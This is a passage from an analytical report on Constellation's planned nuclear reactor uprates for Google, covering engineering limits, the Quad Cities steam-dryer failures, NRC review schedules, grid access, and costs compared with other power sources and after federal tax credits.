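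The fuel sets a stricter limit. Water has to stay in good contact with each fuel rod to carry its heat away. If a rod gets too hot, a film of steam can form on its surface and insulate it, and its metal casing may then fail. The limit therefore depends on the hottest rods, not the average. Designers can raise total output by arranging the fuel so that cooler rods produce more of the heat, but the gain is limited by how uneven the core's heat output is to begin with.

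An uprate also increases the heat a reactor produces after shutdown. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat once the chain reaction stops, at first around 6% or 7% of the earlier power. This decay heat is roughly proportional to the power level, so after an 11% uprate the emergency cooling systems must remove about 11% more heat. The installed systems have nearly always been large enough, according to the manual, though owners may need to modify the safety-relief valves that protect the reactor from excess pressure.

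Engineers call these reserves margins. The operating margin is the gap between normal running conditions and the operating limit. The design margin is the gap between that limit and the point up to which engineers have analyzed the equipment. An uprate reduces the operating margin by moving normal conditions closer to the limit, and aging may already have narrowed both margins. An owner can restore some margin with new hardware, or sometimes with a more detailed calculation if the original was more conservative than necessary.

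Cooling can also limit an uprate. If the example reactor makes 11% more heat and its efficiency rises to 35%, the cooling system must remove about 2,530 MW of heat, up from 2,310 MW. A plant that returns its cooling water to a river or lake must pump more of it or return it warmer, and environmental permits restrict how warm it can be. Plants with cooling towers may have to enlarge them. In warm weather, the condenser can't hold as deep a vacuum, so the turbine gets less energy from each kilogram of steam. An uprate may therefore deliver fewer megawatts on a hot afternoon, when PJM's demand is high, than in winter.

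Faster flow also wears out equipment. Fast-moving water strips the protective oxide from the inside of steel pipes, and the pipes become thinner. Steam and water also make the parts they pass vibrate, and the vibration doesn't always increase smoothly with the flow. Steam passing an opening in a pipe can create strong pressure pulses only at certain speeds, much as air blown across a bottle makes a note. If the pulses match a part's natural frequency, a part that barely moved before may start to vibrate strongly. American plants had more than 60 uprate-related problems between 1997 and the writing of the NRC manual. The most serious ones it describes were steam dryer failures at one of the plants in the Google deal.

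### The steam-dryer failures at Quad Cities

In 2001 Exelon, from which Constellation later separated, asked to raise the thermal power of each Quad Cities reactor by 17.8%, from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt. The extra 446 MWt corresponded to about 149 MWe per reactor, not far below the estimate for Limerick. With the same pipes and pressure, 17.8% more steam has to move about 17.8% faster. The force of flowing steam on an object in its path grows roughly with the square of the steam's speed, so that force would have risen by about 39%.

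Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. About 90 days later, a cover plate on the outside of its steam dryer broke loose. Operators had seen more water in the steam and small disturbances in pressure, water level and steam flow, according to a notice the NRC (2004) sent to other plants. Pieces of the plate had traveled down the main steam line.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group critical of the uprate, noted that at least one fragment passed both main steam isolation valves and reached the turbine building. Those valves must close to seal off the reactor if a steam line breaks. The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would interfere with a safe shutdown, but still wanted to know how extensive the damage could become.

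Exelon attributed the failure to high-cycle fatigue, in which a small stress cracks metal after a huge number of repetitions. At 20 vibrations per second, for example, a part goes through about 156 million cycles in 90 days. Exelon fitted thicker cover plates with stronger welds, increased its monitoring and restarted the reactor.

The repair fixed the plate but didn't stop the vibration. In May 2003 the water content of Unit 2's steam began to rise again, and by May 28 it was above 0.35%, according to a letter about a special inspection by the NRC (2003). Operators cut the reactor back to its old maximum power and shut it down in June. This time they found cracks about 90 inches long through the dryer's outer hood, broken internal braces and three cracked tie bars. Exelon thought vibration from the faster steam was the most likely cause.

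Unit 1's dryer also broke, after about 330 days at the higher power. When Exelon shut the reactor down on November 12, a piece of the dryer measuring about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing. Workers could not find it. Marks on a pump's impeller suggested that the piece had gone through the pump, and Exelon concluded that it was at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve and several steam-line supports. Exelon repaired the equipment, assessed whether the reactor could run safely with the metal still inside, and restarted it on November 29.

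Inspectors found smaller cracks in the dryers at Dresden, where Exelon had raised the power of two similar reactors by 17%. In March 2004, after about eight more months at the higher power, the dryer in Quad Cities Unit 2 had new cracks, some near the previous year's reinforcements. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* (2004) records that the NRC and Exelon discussed uncertainties in Exelon's analysis of the dryer. Two rounds of strengthening had failed to solve the problem, and Exelon did not know precisely what forces the dryer had to withstand.

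Exelon attributed the dryer problems to "a lack of industry experience and knowledge of flow-induced vibration dryer failures", as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In 2005 the company installed new dryers in both units. *Quad Cities Units 1 and 2 Replacement Steam Dryer Analysis* (Wellstein and Waal, 2005), published that December, gave further calculations of stress and fatigue in the new design at the uprated power.

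That was true, but the way owners and regulators reviewed uprates had also contributed. The NRC acknowledged that it and plant owners had given less attention to parts with no safety function, such as steam dryers, than to major safety equipment. But a broken dryer can send metal into equipment needed for safety. The notice's warning also applied to pressurized-water plants, which have no dryer in the reactor vessel but can suffer vibration damage elsewhere.

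The failures led Exelon to commit to checking the steam's moisture daily at Quad Cities and Dresden because wet steam had been the most consistent early sign of a damaged dryer, as Exelon's *Additional Information Regarding NRC Safety Evaluation Revision* explains. The NRC manual now recommends raising power in small, closely monitored steps after an uprate.

When operators see such a sign, they first return the reactor to its old power level. The plant then loses all the output the uprate added, and if Google's contract covers only that output, Google receives nothing from that reactor.

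## Licenses, outages and the schedule to 2032

Constellation has until the end of 2032 to deliver the last of the 890 MW to the PJM grid. In *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Fidlow (2026) estimates that a stretch or extended uprate takes five to seven years, and a measurement uprate two or three. A stretch or extended uprate that began on the day of the announcement would therefore end between late 2031 and late 2033. Constellation started planning before then, but it doesn't have much time to spare.

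### Changes that need a license amendment

Measurement, stretch and extended uprates all raise a reactor's licensed heat output, so the owner needs a license amendment from the NRC. Installing new turbines without changing the heat output generally doesn't require one. The owner evaluates such a change itself and seeks NRC approval first only if the change would affect the license or exceed set limits in the safety analysis.

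The turbine replacements at Byron and Braidwood are of this kind. Constellation began the work at Byron in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

Some projects, such as Limerick's digital safety controls, need a license amendment but add no megawatts. Constellation (2026) priced the controls at $167 million, and the company still needs separate approval to uprate the plant.

### The NRC's review

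To plan an uprate, engineers first study the reactor's design and earlier uprates, calculate the spare margin in each major part, and then estimate cost and risk. If the uprate would be too expensive, they consider a different one. *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the industry research institute EPRI, distinguishes the largest technically achievable uprate from the best one for the owner, which may be smaller.

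The owner then applies for the amendment. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. The NRC also publishes a notice, and the public then has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. The staff set out their findings in a safety evaluation, the main product of the review.

The NRC shortened its target times in a letter of May 7, 2024, according to the NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness*. NEI (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the old and new figures:

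| Class | Earlier target | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | 9 months | 6 months |
| Stretch | 12 months | 9 months |
| Extended | 18 months | 12 months |

According to the NRC, the current targets are also in the formal schedules that took effect on May 23, 2025. Each target covers the time from the staff's acceptance of the application to the safety evaluation. An executive order of the same date directed the agency to replace these targets with fixed deadlines for final decisions, but the NRC has left that to a future rule. In 2026, the NRC capped the fees it charges for these reviews.

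The NRC already had the same targets in the early 2010s, 12 months for extended uprates and six for measurement uprates, and it repeatedly missed both. The table combines overruns and dates from two staff papers, one of them by the NRC (2012).

| Reactor | Class | Target, in months | Actual, in months after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 2 | Extended | 12 | 28 |
| Turkey Point 3 and 4 | Extended | 12 | 15 |
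| St. Lucie 1 | Extended | 12 | 15 |
| St. Lucie 2 | Extended | 12 | 16 |
| Shearon Harris 1 | Measurement | 6 | 11 |
| McGuire 1 and 2 | Measurement | 6 | 13 |

Acceptance took another two to five months at the first two plants and Shearon Harris. The NRC staff were not the only cause of the overruns. At McGuire the owner was slow to answer questions, and at Nine Mile Point 2 the staff blamed the owner's late submittal. At St. Lucie, the NRC staff and an advisory committee were concerned that fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, which affected the safety calculations.

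This time the NRC is changing its review process as well as its targets. *Power Uprate Review Readiness*, a set of NRC slides by Nakanishi, describes a plan to sort the parts of each application by whether they need minimal, limited or comprehensive review. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* summarizes December 2025 meetings at which NRC staff expected most uprates to skip advisory committee review and supported applications that bundle related changes.

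Constellation could save a lot of review time by combining its license applications. At Peach Bottom, the NRC spent 23 months reviewing an extended uprate, 18 months reviewing a wider range of permitted coolant flows and nine months reviewing a measurement uprate, or 50 months in all. In a Constellation presentation, *Analytical and Review Efficiencies for Power Uprate Submittals*, Sarikaya (2025) estimates that a combined application could take 24 months. The NRC's current schedule is more ambitious, because it allows a combined application only as much time as its slowest part, which would be 12 months here.

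Limerick could also avoid an accident analysis discussed at the December meetings. Operators of boiling-water reactors don't have to analyze whether fuel could break up and escape from burst rods in an accident if the reactors stay below 122% of their original licensed heat output and keep their existing fuel design. Limerick's reactors already run about 7% above their original output, and a further increase of 11% to 14% would bring them to between 118% and just under 122% of it.

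There are also reasons to expect delays. The NRC last approved a stretch or extended uprate in 2017, and Fidlow warns that the agency has since lost staff and expertise. The applications will also arrive close together, with 16 expected in 2027 alone. NEI's *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?* reported in 2023 that reviews had become longer as the agency gained experience. NEI represents plant owners, who want faster reviews, but the overruns described above come from the NRC's own papers.

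### Where the 11 reactors stand

No uprate application for any of the 11 reactors was publicly known in early December 2026, although a new filing can take weeks to appear in NRC records. The NRC's calendar of expected applications, last updated in March, has 12 entries for Constellation, five for extended uprates and seven for measurement uprates, all with the plant names withheld. In February the NRC held a closed meeting with Constellation about possible requests for unnamed plants, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026).

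The calendar's annual summary counts two extended uprate applications for 2026, totaling 1,014 MWt, or about 335 MWe. That is close to the 343 MW estimated for Limerick's two reactors, so the applications may be for Limerick, but LaSalle's reactors are about the same size. The calendar's list by reactor shows only one of the two applications, due in the last quarter. The NRC's July 2025 version listed both, so one may have been delayed or dropped.

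Salem is the only plant in the deal listed on the calendar. PSEG, which operates it, plans to apply for stretch uprates at both reactors in the second quarter of 2027. This makes it more likely that the published gain of 97 MW is for the whole plant, because a gain that large for Constellation's share alone would probably require more than a stretch uprate.

| Plant | Likely amendment | Status, December 2026 | Current licenses end |
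|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick (probable) | Extended | No application announced | 2044 and 2049 |
| Salem | Stretch | Applications planned for spring 2027 | 2036 and 2040 |
| Byron | None for turbines | Turbine work began in March 2026 | 2044 and 2046 |
| Braidwood | None for turbines | Turbine work planned | 2046 and 2047 |
| LaSalle | Probably extended | No application announced | 2042 and 2043 |
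| Quad Cities | Small, if any | No application announced | 2032 for both |

Most of these licenses expire before Google's contract does. Only the later of Limerick's two licenses would outlast a single 20-year term starting in 2028. If each uprate has its own term, the last could end in 2052, after all the current licenses have expired.

Quad Cities is the urgent case because both of its licenses expire in December 2032, the same month the last uprates are due. Constellation presumably intends to renew them, since it would have little reason to put new equipment into reactors that were about to close. An owner that applies at least five years before a license expires may keep the reactor running while the NRC decides, so the deadline for Quad Cities is December 2027.

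License renewal is now fairly routine. In 2026 the NRC approved extensions for the Hatch and Robinson plants within 12 months of accepting the applications, according to ANS's *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension*. None of the six plants in the Google deal was then awaiting a decision. According to the same article, nine more renewal applications are expected in 2027, when the NRC will also be handling the surge of uprates.

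### Equipment, outages and testing

Owners order major equipment while the NRC is still reviewing the application, or earlier. According to Fidlow's supplier interviews and recent price quotes, steam dryers, turbines, generators, main transformers, moisture separator reheaters and feedwater heaters take more than two years to deliver. Some backlogs are five years or longer. The companies that make nuclear turbines also make turbines for gas plants, and transformer makers are short of a special steel used in transformer cores. A part ordered in October 2026 with a five-year wait would arrive in October 2031, leaving time for at most one refueling outage before the deadline.

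A large uprate can involve ten or more major modifications, so owners usually spread the work over several outages. From 2027 through 2032, a reactor that refuels every 24 months has about three outages, and one that refuels every 18 months has about four. The example below shows how an extended uprate might proceed at a reactor with a 24-month cycle, using illustrative dates rather than Constellation's schedule.

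| Step | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Study, detailed engineering and first orders | By late 2026 | Needed before the application |
| Application to the NRC | December 2026 | The calendar's last quarter of 2026 |
| NRC accepts the application | February to May 2027 | Two to five months in past cases |
| Safety evaluation | February to May 2028 | The 12-month target |
| Installation | Outages in 2028 and 2030 | Work split over two outages |
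| Full new output | Later in 2030 | After testing |

In this example, the NRC could take as long as it did at Nine Mile Point 2 and still finish in 2029, before the second outage, so the delay would cost nothing. But if the turbine arrived a few months too late for the 2030 outage, the owner would probably have to wait until 2032 to install it. A reactor gaining 171 MW would lose about 2.8 million MWh of added output over those two years, worth roughly $200 million at the average energy price of early 2026.

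A slow review would do more harm to a project that starts late. Constellation plans to apply for an extended power uprate for one reactor in the last quarter of 2030, and the NRC would finish its review in early 2032 at the earliest. If that reactor is in the Google deal, this would leave at most one outage before the deadline.

Google's first new power, due in 2028, will probably come from turbine work or a measurement uprate, not an extended uprate. The turbine work is already under way, and a measurement uprate filed in early 2027 could be approved by the end of that year.

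After the final outage, operators raise the power in steps of a few percent. They hold it at each level while engineers compare vibration, steam moisture and other readings with their predictions, and raise it again only if they match. If a part vibrates too much, the reactor may have to stay at lower power until the next outage.

### Permission to use the grid

A plant's connection agreement with PJM caps how much power it may send onto the grid. To exceed the cap, the owner has to make a new request, even for a turbine replacement that needs no NRC amendment. PJM then studies whether nearby lines, transformers and circuit breakers can handle the extra power, and the owner pays for any upgrades its project requires. PJM also decides how much of the increase may count as capacity. The owner could sell energy from any part that doesn't count, but would earn nothing for that part in the capacity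 market.

Fidlow cites a national median of around five years for this process, from the first request to commercial operation, with large differences between regions. Fidlow also notes that the cost of grid upgrades has stopped some uprates from going ahead.

Uprates are usually easier to connect to the grid than new plants because the site already has a substation and high-voltage lines, and an extra 50 or 100 MW is less likely to overload them than a new 1,000 MW plant. Uprates don't get automatic priority, but PJM and other grid operators have created faster routes for selected projects that can supply power reliably. In 2025, for example, PJM let 51 projects, many of them uprates, join a study that was already under way. Neither Google nor Constellation has said which of the 11 reactors have permission for their extra output.

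### The record of earlier uprates

Sarikaya lists implementation times of 76 months for an earlier extended uprate at Nine Mile Point 2 and 62 months for one at Peach Bottom, including the related approvals that followed each. A 76-month project starting in October 2026 would end in February 2033, just past Google's deadline.

It's harder to tell how often uprates delivered the output their owners expected. The usual total of 8,000 MWe doesn't measure this, because Fidlow calculates it from the 24,146 MWt of extra heat that the NRC approved, assuming that plants turned a third of it into electricity. An uprate that the owner never fully used would still count in full. Quad Cities and Fort Calhoun both had to give up approved increases for a time, but these two cases don't show how common the problem was. Fidlow also says that poorly executed uprates lengthened outages and caused unplanned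 shutdowns. If a 1,100 MW reactor gains 80 MW but its capacity factor drops from 93% to 86%, it produces no more electricity in a year than before.

Late equipment is the most likely cause of delay for the Google uprates, since missing one outage can delay an uprate by up to two years. Incomplete applications and slow answers to the NRC are the next most likely causes, judging by the reviews of the early 2010s. Grid upgrades are harder to rank without PJM's study results. Vibration is less likely to surprise engineers than it was in 2002, but it could still force a reactor to run below its new power limit.

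### UPRISE and Google's 25%

The Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Utility Power Reactor Incremental Scaling Effort, or UPRISE, on March 12, 2026. DOE's nuclear and lending offices run the program together, according to its *The Nation’s Nuclear Reactor Fleet Is on the Rise* (2026). The first phase examines the business case for expansion, including whether suppliers are ready. In October, DOE conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion, according to Patel's *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (2026).

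A May 2025 executive order told DOE to facilitate 5 GW of uprates by 2030. POWER Magazine's *DOE Unveils Initiative to Add 5 GW of Nuclear Capacity* gives the UPRISE targets as 2.5 GW by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029, which include restarts and life extensions as well as uprates. Extending a plant's life keeps capacity on the grid but doesn't add any, so including it makes the target much easier to meet.

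Corio puts the goal at 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030, and expects Google's agreements to "enable" nearly 25% of it by the end of the decade. A full 25% would be 1,250 MW. Google's agreement to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa accounts for a little over 600 MW. The rest has to come from uprates, mostly Constellation's, but the deadline for those is the end of 2032. The table shows how the share depends on what Constellation finishes by the end of 2030, using the estimates for each plant and assuming that the Google deal includes all the turbine work at Byron and Braidwood.

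| Constellation uprates finished by the end of 2030 | New output | Total with Duane Arnold | Share of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 MW | 600 MW | 12% |
| Byron and Braidwood turbines, and Salem | 255 MW | 855 MW | 17% |
| These and one Limerick reactor | 426 MW | 1,026 MW | 21% |
| These and both Limerick reactors | 598 MW | 1,198 MW | 24% |
| All 11 reactors | 890 MW | 1,490 MW | 30% |

Google's figure is therefore possible, but only if Constellation finishes about two-thirds of the work in the first three years of deliveries. Both Limerick reactors would probably have to be ready, and Constellation hasn't announced an application for either. Google's Georgia agreement could make up part of a shortfall, but Corio gives no size for it, and the NRC doesn't expect applications for two of those four reactors until late 2028. If DOE's deadline is 2029, Google will find it much harder to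 reach 25%.

### How much more the US fleet could add

The New York Times estimate of another 6,000 to 8,000 MW from US uprates is hard to trace any further. The passage that Miller quotes doesn't name the companies and analysts behind it or explain their method. It also says "as much as", so the range is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Other estimates are lower:

| Origin | New output | What it includes |
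|---|---|---|
| NRC calendar, March 2026 | 2,422 MW | Applications that owners expect to file by 2032 |
| NEI survey, 2024 | 3,000 MW | Uprates that owners were planning or considering |
| Fidlow, 2026 | About 5,000 MW | 2,000 MW of expected applications, 2,000 MW of other uprates and 1,000 MW from better efficiency |
| The New York Times, October 2026 | 6,000 to 8,000 MW | Not explained |

Nakanishi's slides for the NRC also forecast 3,000 MW, but they match the NEI survey so closely that the figure is probably not a separate estimate.

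Fidlow's figure for uprates assumes that reactors can match what similar reactors have already achieved. Reaching 8,000 MW would probably mean going further. Reactor makers think boiling-water reactors could run at 130% of their original heat output and pressurized-water reactors at about 120%, compared with averages of 114% and 105% today. If every US reactor reached those levels, the fleet would gain very roughly 14,000 MW. The range of 6,000 to 8,000 MW is therefore physically plausible, but many pressurized-water plants would need new steam generators, which owners have usually considered too expensive.

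## What the new capacity costs and why it needed a buyer

Constellation plans to spend more than $4.3 billion on the uprates for Google. Power companies usually compare projects by cost per kilowatt, a thousandth of a megawatt:

$4.3 billion ÷ 890,000 kW ≈ $4,830 per kilowatt

The Illinois work costs less per kilowatt than the rest. Miller quotes figures from Crain's of $2 billion for 450 MW, or about $4,440 per kilowatt. The other $2.3 billion is for 440 MW at Salem and probably Limerick, or about $5,230 per kilowatt. Rounding may explain some of this gap. If the Illinois total were really $2.1 billion, for example, the gap would shrink by more than half.

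The turbine work at Byron and Braidwood costs more per kilowatt than the Illinois average. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *Top US Nuke Plant Owner Wants to Add Equivalent of One Reactor* reported that Constellation was spending $800 million there to gain 135 MW, or $5,930 per kilowatt. The company later raised the expected gain to 158 MW for the same money, which lowered the cost to $5,060 per kilowatt. If the Google deal includes this work, the other 292 MW in Illinois costs about $4,110 per kilowatt. But the cost per kilowatt doesn't reflect that the turbine projects need no extra fuel and replace aging machines that Constellation might have had to overhaul anyway.

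World Nuclear News reports a combined cost of more than $7 billion for the 1,080 MW that Google and Amazon are buying, or about $6,500 per kilowatt. This is well above Google's cost per kilowatt because Amazon's much smaller contract accounts for about $3 billion of the total.

### From the investment to a price per megawatt-hour

To turn the investment into a cost per megawatt-hour, treat it like a mortgage that Constellation repays in equal yearly amounts over Google's 20-year contract. The interest rate stands for the average return that lenders and shareholders require. At 8%, the calculation is:

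annual payment = $4.3 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ $438 million

$438 million ÷ 7.25 million MWh ≈ $60 per MWh

The result depends heavily on the interest rate, and less on how long the reactors keep running.

| Interest rate | Annual payment over 20 years | Cost per MWh over 20 years | Cost per MWh over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $345 million | $48 | $39 |
| 6% | $375 million | $52 | $43 |
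| 8% | $438 million | $60 | $53 |
| 10% | $505 million | $70 | $63 |
| 12% | $576 million | $79 | $74 |

The 30-year column applies only if the NRC renews most of the reactors' licenses and Constellation finds a buyer for the last ten years.

The $60 figure leaves out several costs. If Constellation spends the money an average of two years before the new output arrives, interest at 8% adds about $10 per MWh. Fuel adds around $6 per MWh for output that comes from extra heat.

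The work may also lengthen refueling outages, which would reduce the reactors' existing output. If each of the 11 reactors produces 1,100 MW and stays shut for 20 extra days in total, Constellation would lose about 5.8 million MWh, worth $421 million at the average price of early 2026. Recovering that over 20 years would add another $6 per MWh.

With all three additions, the cost comes to a little over $80 per MWh before tax credits. This rough estimate assumes the uprates deliver all 890 MW at a 93% capacity factor.

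### How the uprates compare with other new supply

The table uses the same 8% rate and 20-year period for other kinds of plant. The inputs are approximate, so the results show scale better than exact rankings.

| Source | Investment per kW | Investment per MWh | Main running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google uprates | $4,830 | $60 | About $6 for fuel, and few extra staff |
| Restart of a closed reactor | $1,900 | $24 | Fuel and a full plant staff |
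| New large reactor | $15,700 | $196 | Fuel and a full plant staff |
| New gas plant | $2,400 | $40 | About $26 for fuel, with gas at $4 per million Btu |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | $7,100 | $89 | Maintenance only |

Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* attributes about $1.6 billion to "the restart", presumably that of Constellation's 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Restarts are the cheapest new nuclear capacity to build, but the owner has to staff and run the whole plant again, whereas an uprated plant already has its workforce. Very few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

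The new-reactor figure comes from the two most recent large reactors in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. They cost around $35 billion for 2,234 MW, including interest during construction, which the other rows leave out. They should also run for at least 60 years. Even spread over 40 years, the investment comes to about $160 per MWh, far more than for the uprates. Later reactors of the same design may be cheaper, but no one has yet built one in the United States.

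Gas is the closest competitor. The table's estimate is for a plant that runs 70% of the time and costs $2,400 per kilowatt to build, roughly what developers were quoting by late 2025 after a rush of turbine orders. At these prices, electricity from a new gas plant would cost about $66 per MWh plus maintenance, below the $80 estimate for the uprates before tax credits. If gas rose to $7, the cost would be about $86. A gas plant also emits carbon dioxide, which matters to a buyer with Google's climate goals.

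The solar estimate is for enough panels to match the uprates' annual output, or about 3,900 MW at PJM's solar capacity factor. At $1,400 per kilowatt, they would cost roughly $5.5 billion. Batteries that could supply 890 MW for four hours would add about $0.9 billion at $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage. The panels and batteries together still could not supply 890 MW through a winter night. Panels last about 30 years, so their cost over a full life would be lower, though the batteries would need replacing sooner.

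The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that, without subsidies, new nuclear power costs $141 to $220 per MWh, compared with $48 to $109 for efficient gas plants and $50 to $131 for solar with storage. The uprates are therefore cheap for nuclear power and competitive with gas and solar, but they aren't clearly the cheapest option.

### Federal tax credits after the 2025 law

Two federal tax credits affect these sums. Congress created both in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and kept them for nuclear power, with new restrictions, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025.

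The tax credit for existing reactors, section 45U, works like a price floor. It pays up to $15 per MWh when a plant earns $25 per MWh or less, if the owner meets wage rules. The credit falls by 80 cents for each extra dollar the plant earns, reaching zero at $43.75. These amounts are before inflation adjustments. A plant that sells power at $30 gets a credit of $11, for a total of $41, while one that sells at $72.54 gets nothing. The credit ends after 2032.

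New output can qualify for a more generous credit, even when it comes from an old plant. The owner chooses between two forms:

- A production credit (section 45Y) pays about $30 per MWh for ten years, whatever the market price. On 7.25 million MWh, that is about $218 million a year. Spread over 20 years at 8%, it is worth about $20 per MWh.
- An investment credit (section 48E) returns 30% of the eligible cost. If all $4.3 billion were eligible, it would be worth $1.29 billion and would cut the $60 investment cost to $42.

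An owner can't claim both the credit for existing output and the credit for new output on the same megawatt-hour. The 2025 law keeps the full credits for new nuclear output if construction begins by the end of 2033, so the Google uprates should meet that deadline. Projects that began after 2025 must also limit their use of equipment from companies tied to China, Russia and certain other countries. The deadlines are much tighter for wind and solar, where a project that hadn't begun construction by July 4, 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

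If the uprates receive the full credit, their estimated cost falls from a little over $80 to about $60 per MWh. Without knowing Google's price, outsiders can't tell how the two companies divide that benefit.

### Why market prices were not enough

At early 2026 prices, Constellation could make money on the uprates without Google. Energy sold for an average of $72.54 per megawatt-hour, and the latest capacity price would add almost $15, for a total of about $87. This exceeds the estimated cost even before tax credits.

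But Constellation would need prices to stay near that level into the 2050s. According to Monitoring Analytics' annual reports, the average energy price in PJM was about $71 in 2008, $35 in 2012, $22 in 2020, $80 in 2022 and $31 in 2023. From 2009 through 2024, it exceeded $60 in only one year. At $35, the new output would bring in about $254 million a year from energy sales, well short of the $438 million needed to repay the investment at 8%. The owner of a merchant plant can reduce this risk by selling power a few years ahead, but the ordinary futures market doesn't extend 20 years.

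Constellation's size is another reason for caution, because new supply tends to lower the price that all its other plants receive. Its reactors produced about 44 million MWh in the second quarter of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. If prices fell by 50 cents per MWh, revenue from that output would drop by $22 million a quarter. The real loss would be smaller because Constellation sells some power under existing contracts and some outside PJM.

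Constellation's former parent, Exelon, had already abandoned uprates at two of the plants for this reason. It began a large uprate program in 2009, but the shale gas boom then lowered gas and electricity prices. Exelon postponed extended uprates at LaSalle and Limerick, then canceled both in June 2013, citing market conditions. It wrote off more than $100 million on canceled uprates that year. It still went ahead with an uprate at Peach Bottom, so it hadn't given up on the technology.

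LaSalle is now in the Google deal, and Limerick probably is too. Engineers knew in 2013 that both plants could produce more. Since then, electricity prices have risen, the federal government has introduced the tax credits, and technology companies have begun offering 20-year contracts. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, but the 2013 decision shows that a feasible uprate can go unbuilt for more than a decade when its owner has to rely on the market.

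Low prices threatened existing reactors as well. In 2016, Exelon announced that it would close Clinton and Quad Cities, but reversed the decision after Illinois agreed to subsidize them. Constellation (2025) describes Meta's 20-year contract for Clinton as a successor to that ratepayer-funded subsidy, which ends in 2027. Exelon also planned to close Byron in 2021, until the state approved more support. Constellation is now installing new turbines there.

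### How a contract lowers the cost of financing

Lenders want to know that a borrower can make its payments in bad years. A fixed-price contract makes them more confident of that, so they usually lend a larger share of the cost at a lower rate. Shareholders may also accept a smaller return because they are taking less risk. The example below uses invented but plausible terms.

| | Market sales only | 20-year contract |
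|---|---|---|
| Share borrowed, and interest rate | 50% at 8% | 75% at 6% |
| Share from shareholders, and required return | 50% at 12% | 25% at 10% |
| Average cost of money | 10% | 7% |
| Investment cost per MWh | $70 | $56 |

In this example, the contract saves about $14 per MWh, or $99 million a year, without changing anything at the plants. Google can pay less than Constellation would need to expect to earn from market sales, and still give Constellation an acceptable return. Corio makes a version of this argument when she says Google's long commitments help projects obtain "the most efficient sources of capital".

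The argument is weaker for Constellation than for a small developer. Constellation is large and has many profitable plants, so it could probably borrow $4.3 billion without assigning Google's payments to a lender. The contract may matter mainly by giving the company's directors a reason to spend the money on uprates rather than buy other plants or return it to shareholders. The contract does little about the risk of cost overruns.

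A federal loan could lower the cost further. The Department of Energy has conditionally offered Constellation $5 billion. World Nuclear News reports that the loan program can finance up to 80% of eligible uprate costs, which would be $3.44 billion for the whole Google project. If the federal rate were 1.5 percentage points below a commercial one, Constellation would save about $52 million in interest in the first full year, or $7 per MWh. The actual saving may be smaller because the Department of Energy's list of plants doesn't include Salem and the $5 billion also has to cover plants outside the Google deal.

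Constellation has already received a $1 billion federal loan to restart Crane, where Microsoft has contracted for the power, and said the loan would lower the cost of financing. The Energy Department has also offered more than $4 billion to Vistra, another merchant owner, for uprates and modernization at its reactors in Pennsylvania and Ohio, according to Industrial Info Resources. Federal lending is becoming common in these projects, although none of the money for Constellation's uprates is final.

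### What the 2,700 MW agreement adds

The supply agreement could be worth more to Constellation than the uprate contract. It covers more than three times as much energy each year, and Constellation has already paid for most of the plants that will supply it. American reactors cost roughly $30 per MWh to run on average, so a contract price of $70 would leave about $40 for profit, taxes and debt. Constellation has to recover $4.3 billion of new spending on the uprates before they earn a similar profit.

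A higher price in one contract may also offset a lower price in the other. If Google pays $18.50 per MWh more for the 2,700 MW than Constellation would have earned in the market, the extra revenue would be about $438 million a year, enough to cover the entire annual payment on the uprates at 8%. Google might therefore pay a modest price for the new output and a generous one for the rest, or the reverse.

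The agreement is more valuable because it will outlast current government support for existing reactors. Illinois's support for Quad Cities, Byron and Braidwood ends in mid-2027, and the federal credit, which acts as a price floor, ends after 2032. If the 15-year agreement begins in 2027 or later, it will run for at least nine years without that floor. Google described the agreement as long-term revenue certainty for operating plants, according to Reuters. That certainty will matter most after the federal credit ends.

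Constellation had other customers for its existing output. According to the American Nuclear Society, it signed contracts for 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, of which about 890 MW came from existing generation (the match with Google's 890 MW is a coincidence). The other 30 MW was new output from an uprate at Dresden that will help supply Walmart. Buyers that also commit to a large amount of new output are less common, and Constellation may have offered Google better terms on the 2,700 MW in return.

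### Price estimates and the reaction of investors

Earlier contracts give some idea of what Google might be paying. In January 2025, the US government agreed to pay Constellation $840 million over ten years for more than a million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, according to Bloomberg (2025). That is a little under $84 per MWh, though the price may include capacity and other services. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated the price of Microsoft's 2024 contract for Three Mile Island at $110 to $115 per MWh. Neither Microsoft nor Constellation has confirmed that figure.

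If Google's price is between $60, the estimated cost after tax credits, and $115, it will pay between $435 million and $834 million a year for the uprates' output. A price in the lower half of that range seems more likely, because Google is buying much more than Microsoft did and could probably have bought energy and capacity in the market for around $87. But it may have paid extra for clean-energy attributes or to be able to say that it had added supply.

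The government contract also makes it less clear who is paying for the turbines. Bloomberg reported that the contract would give Constellation the funds for upgrades adding about 135 MW, the same amount the company had announced for Byron and Braidwood. Those projects may therefore have had financial support before the Google agreement. If the 890 MW also includes them, Constellation has used two contracts to justify the same investment.

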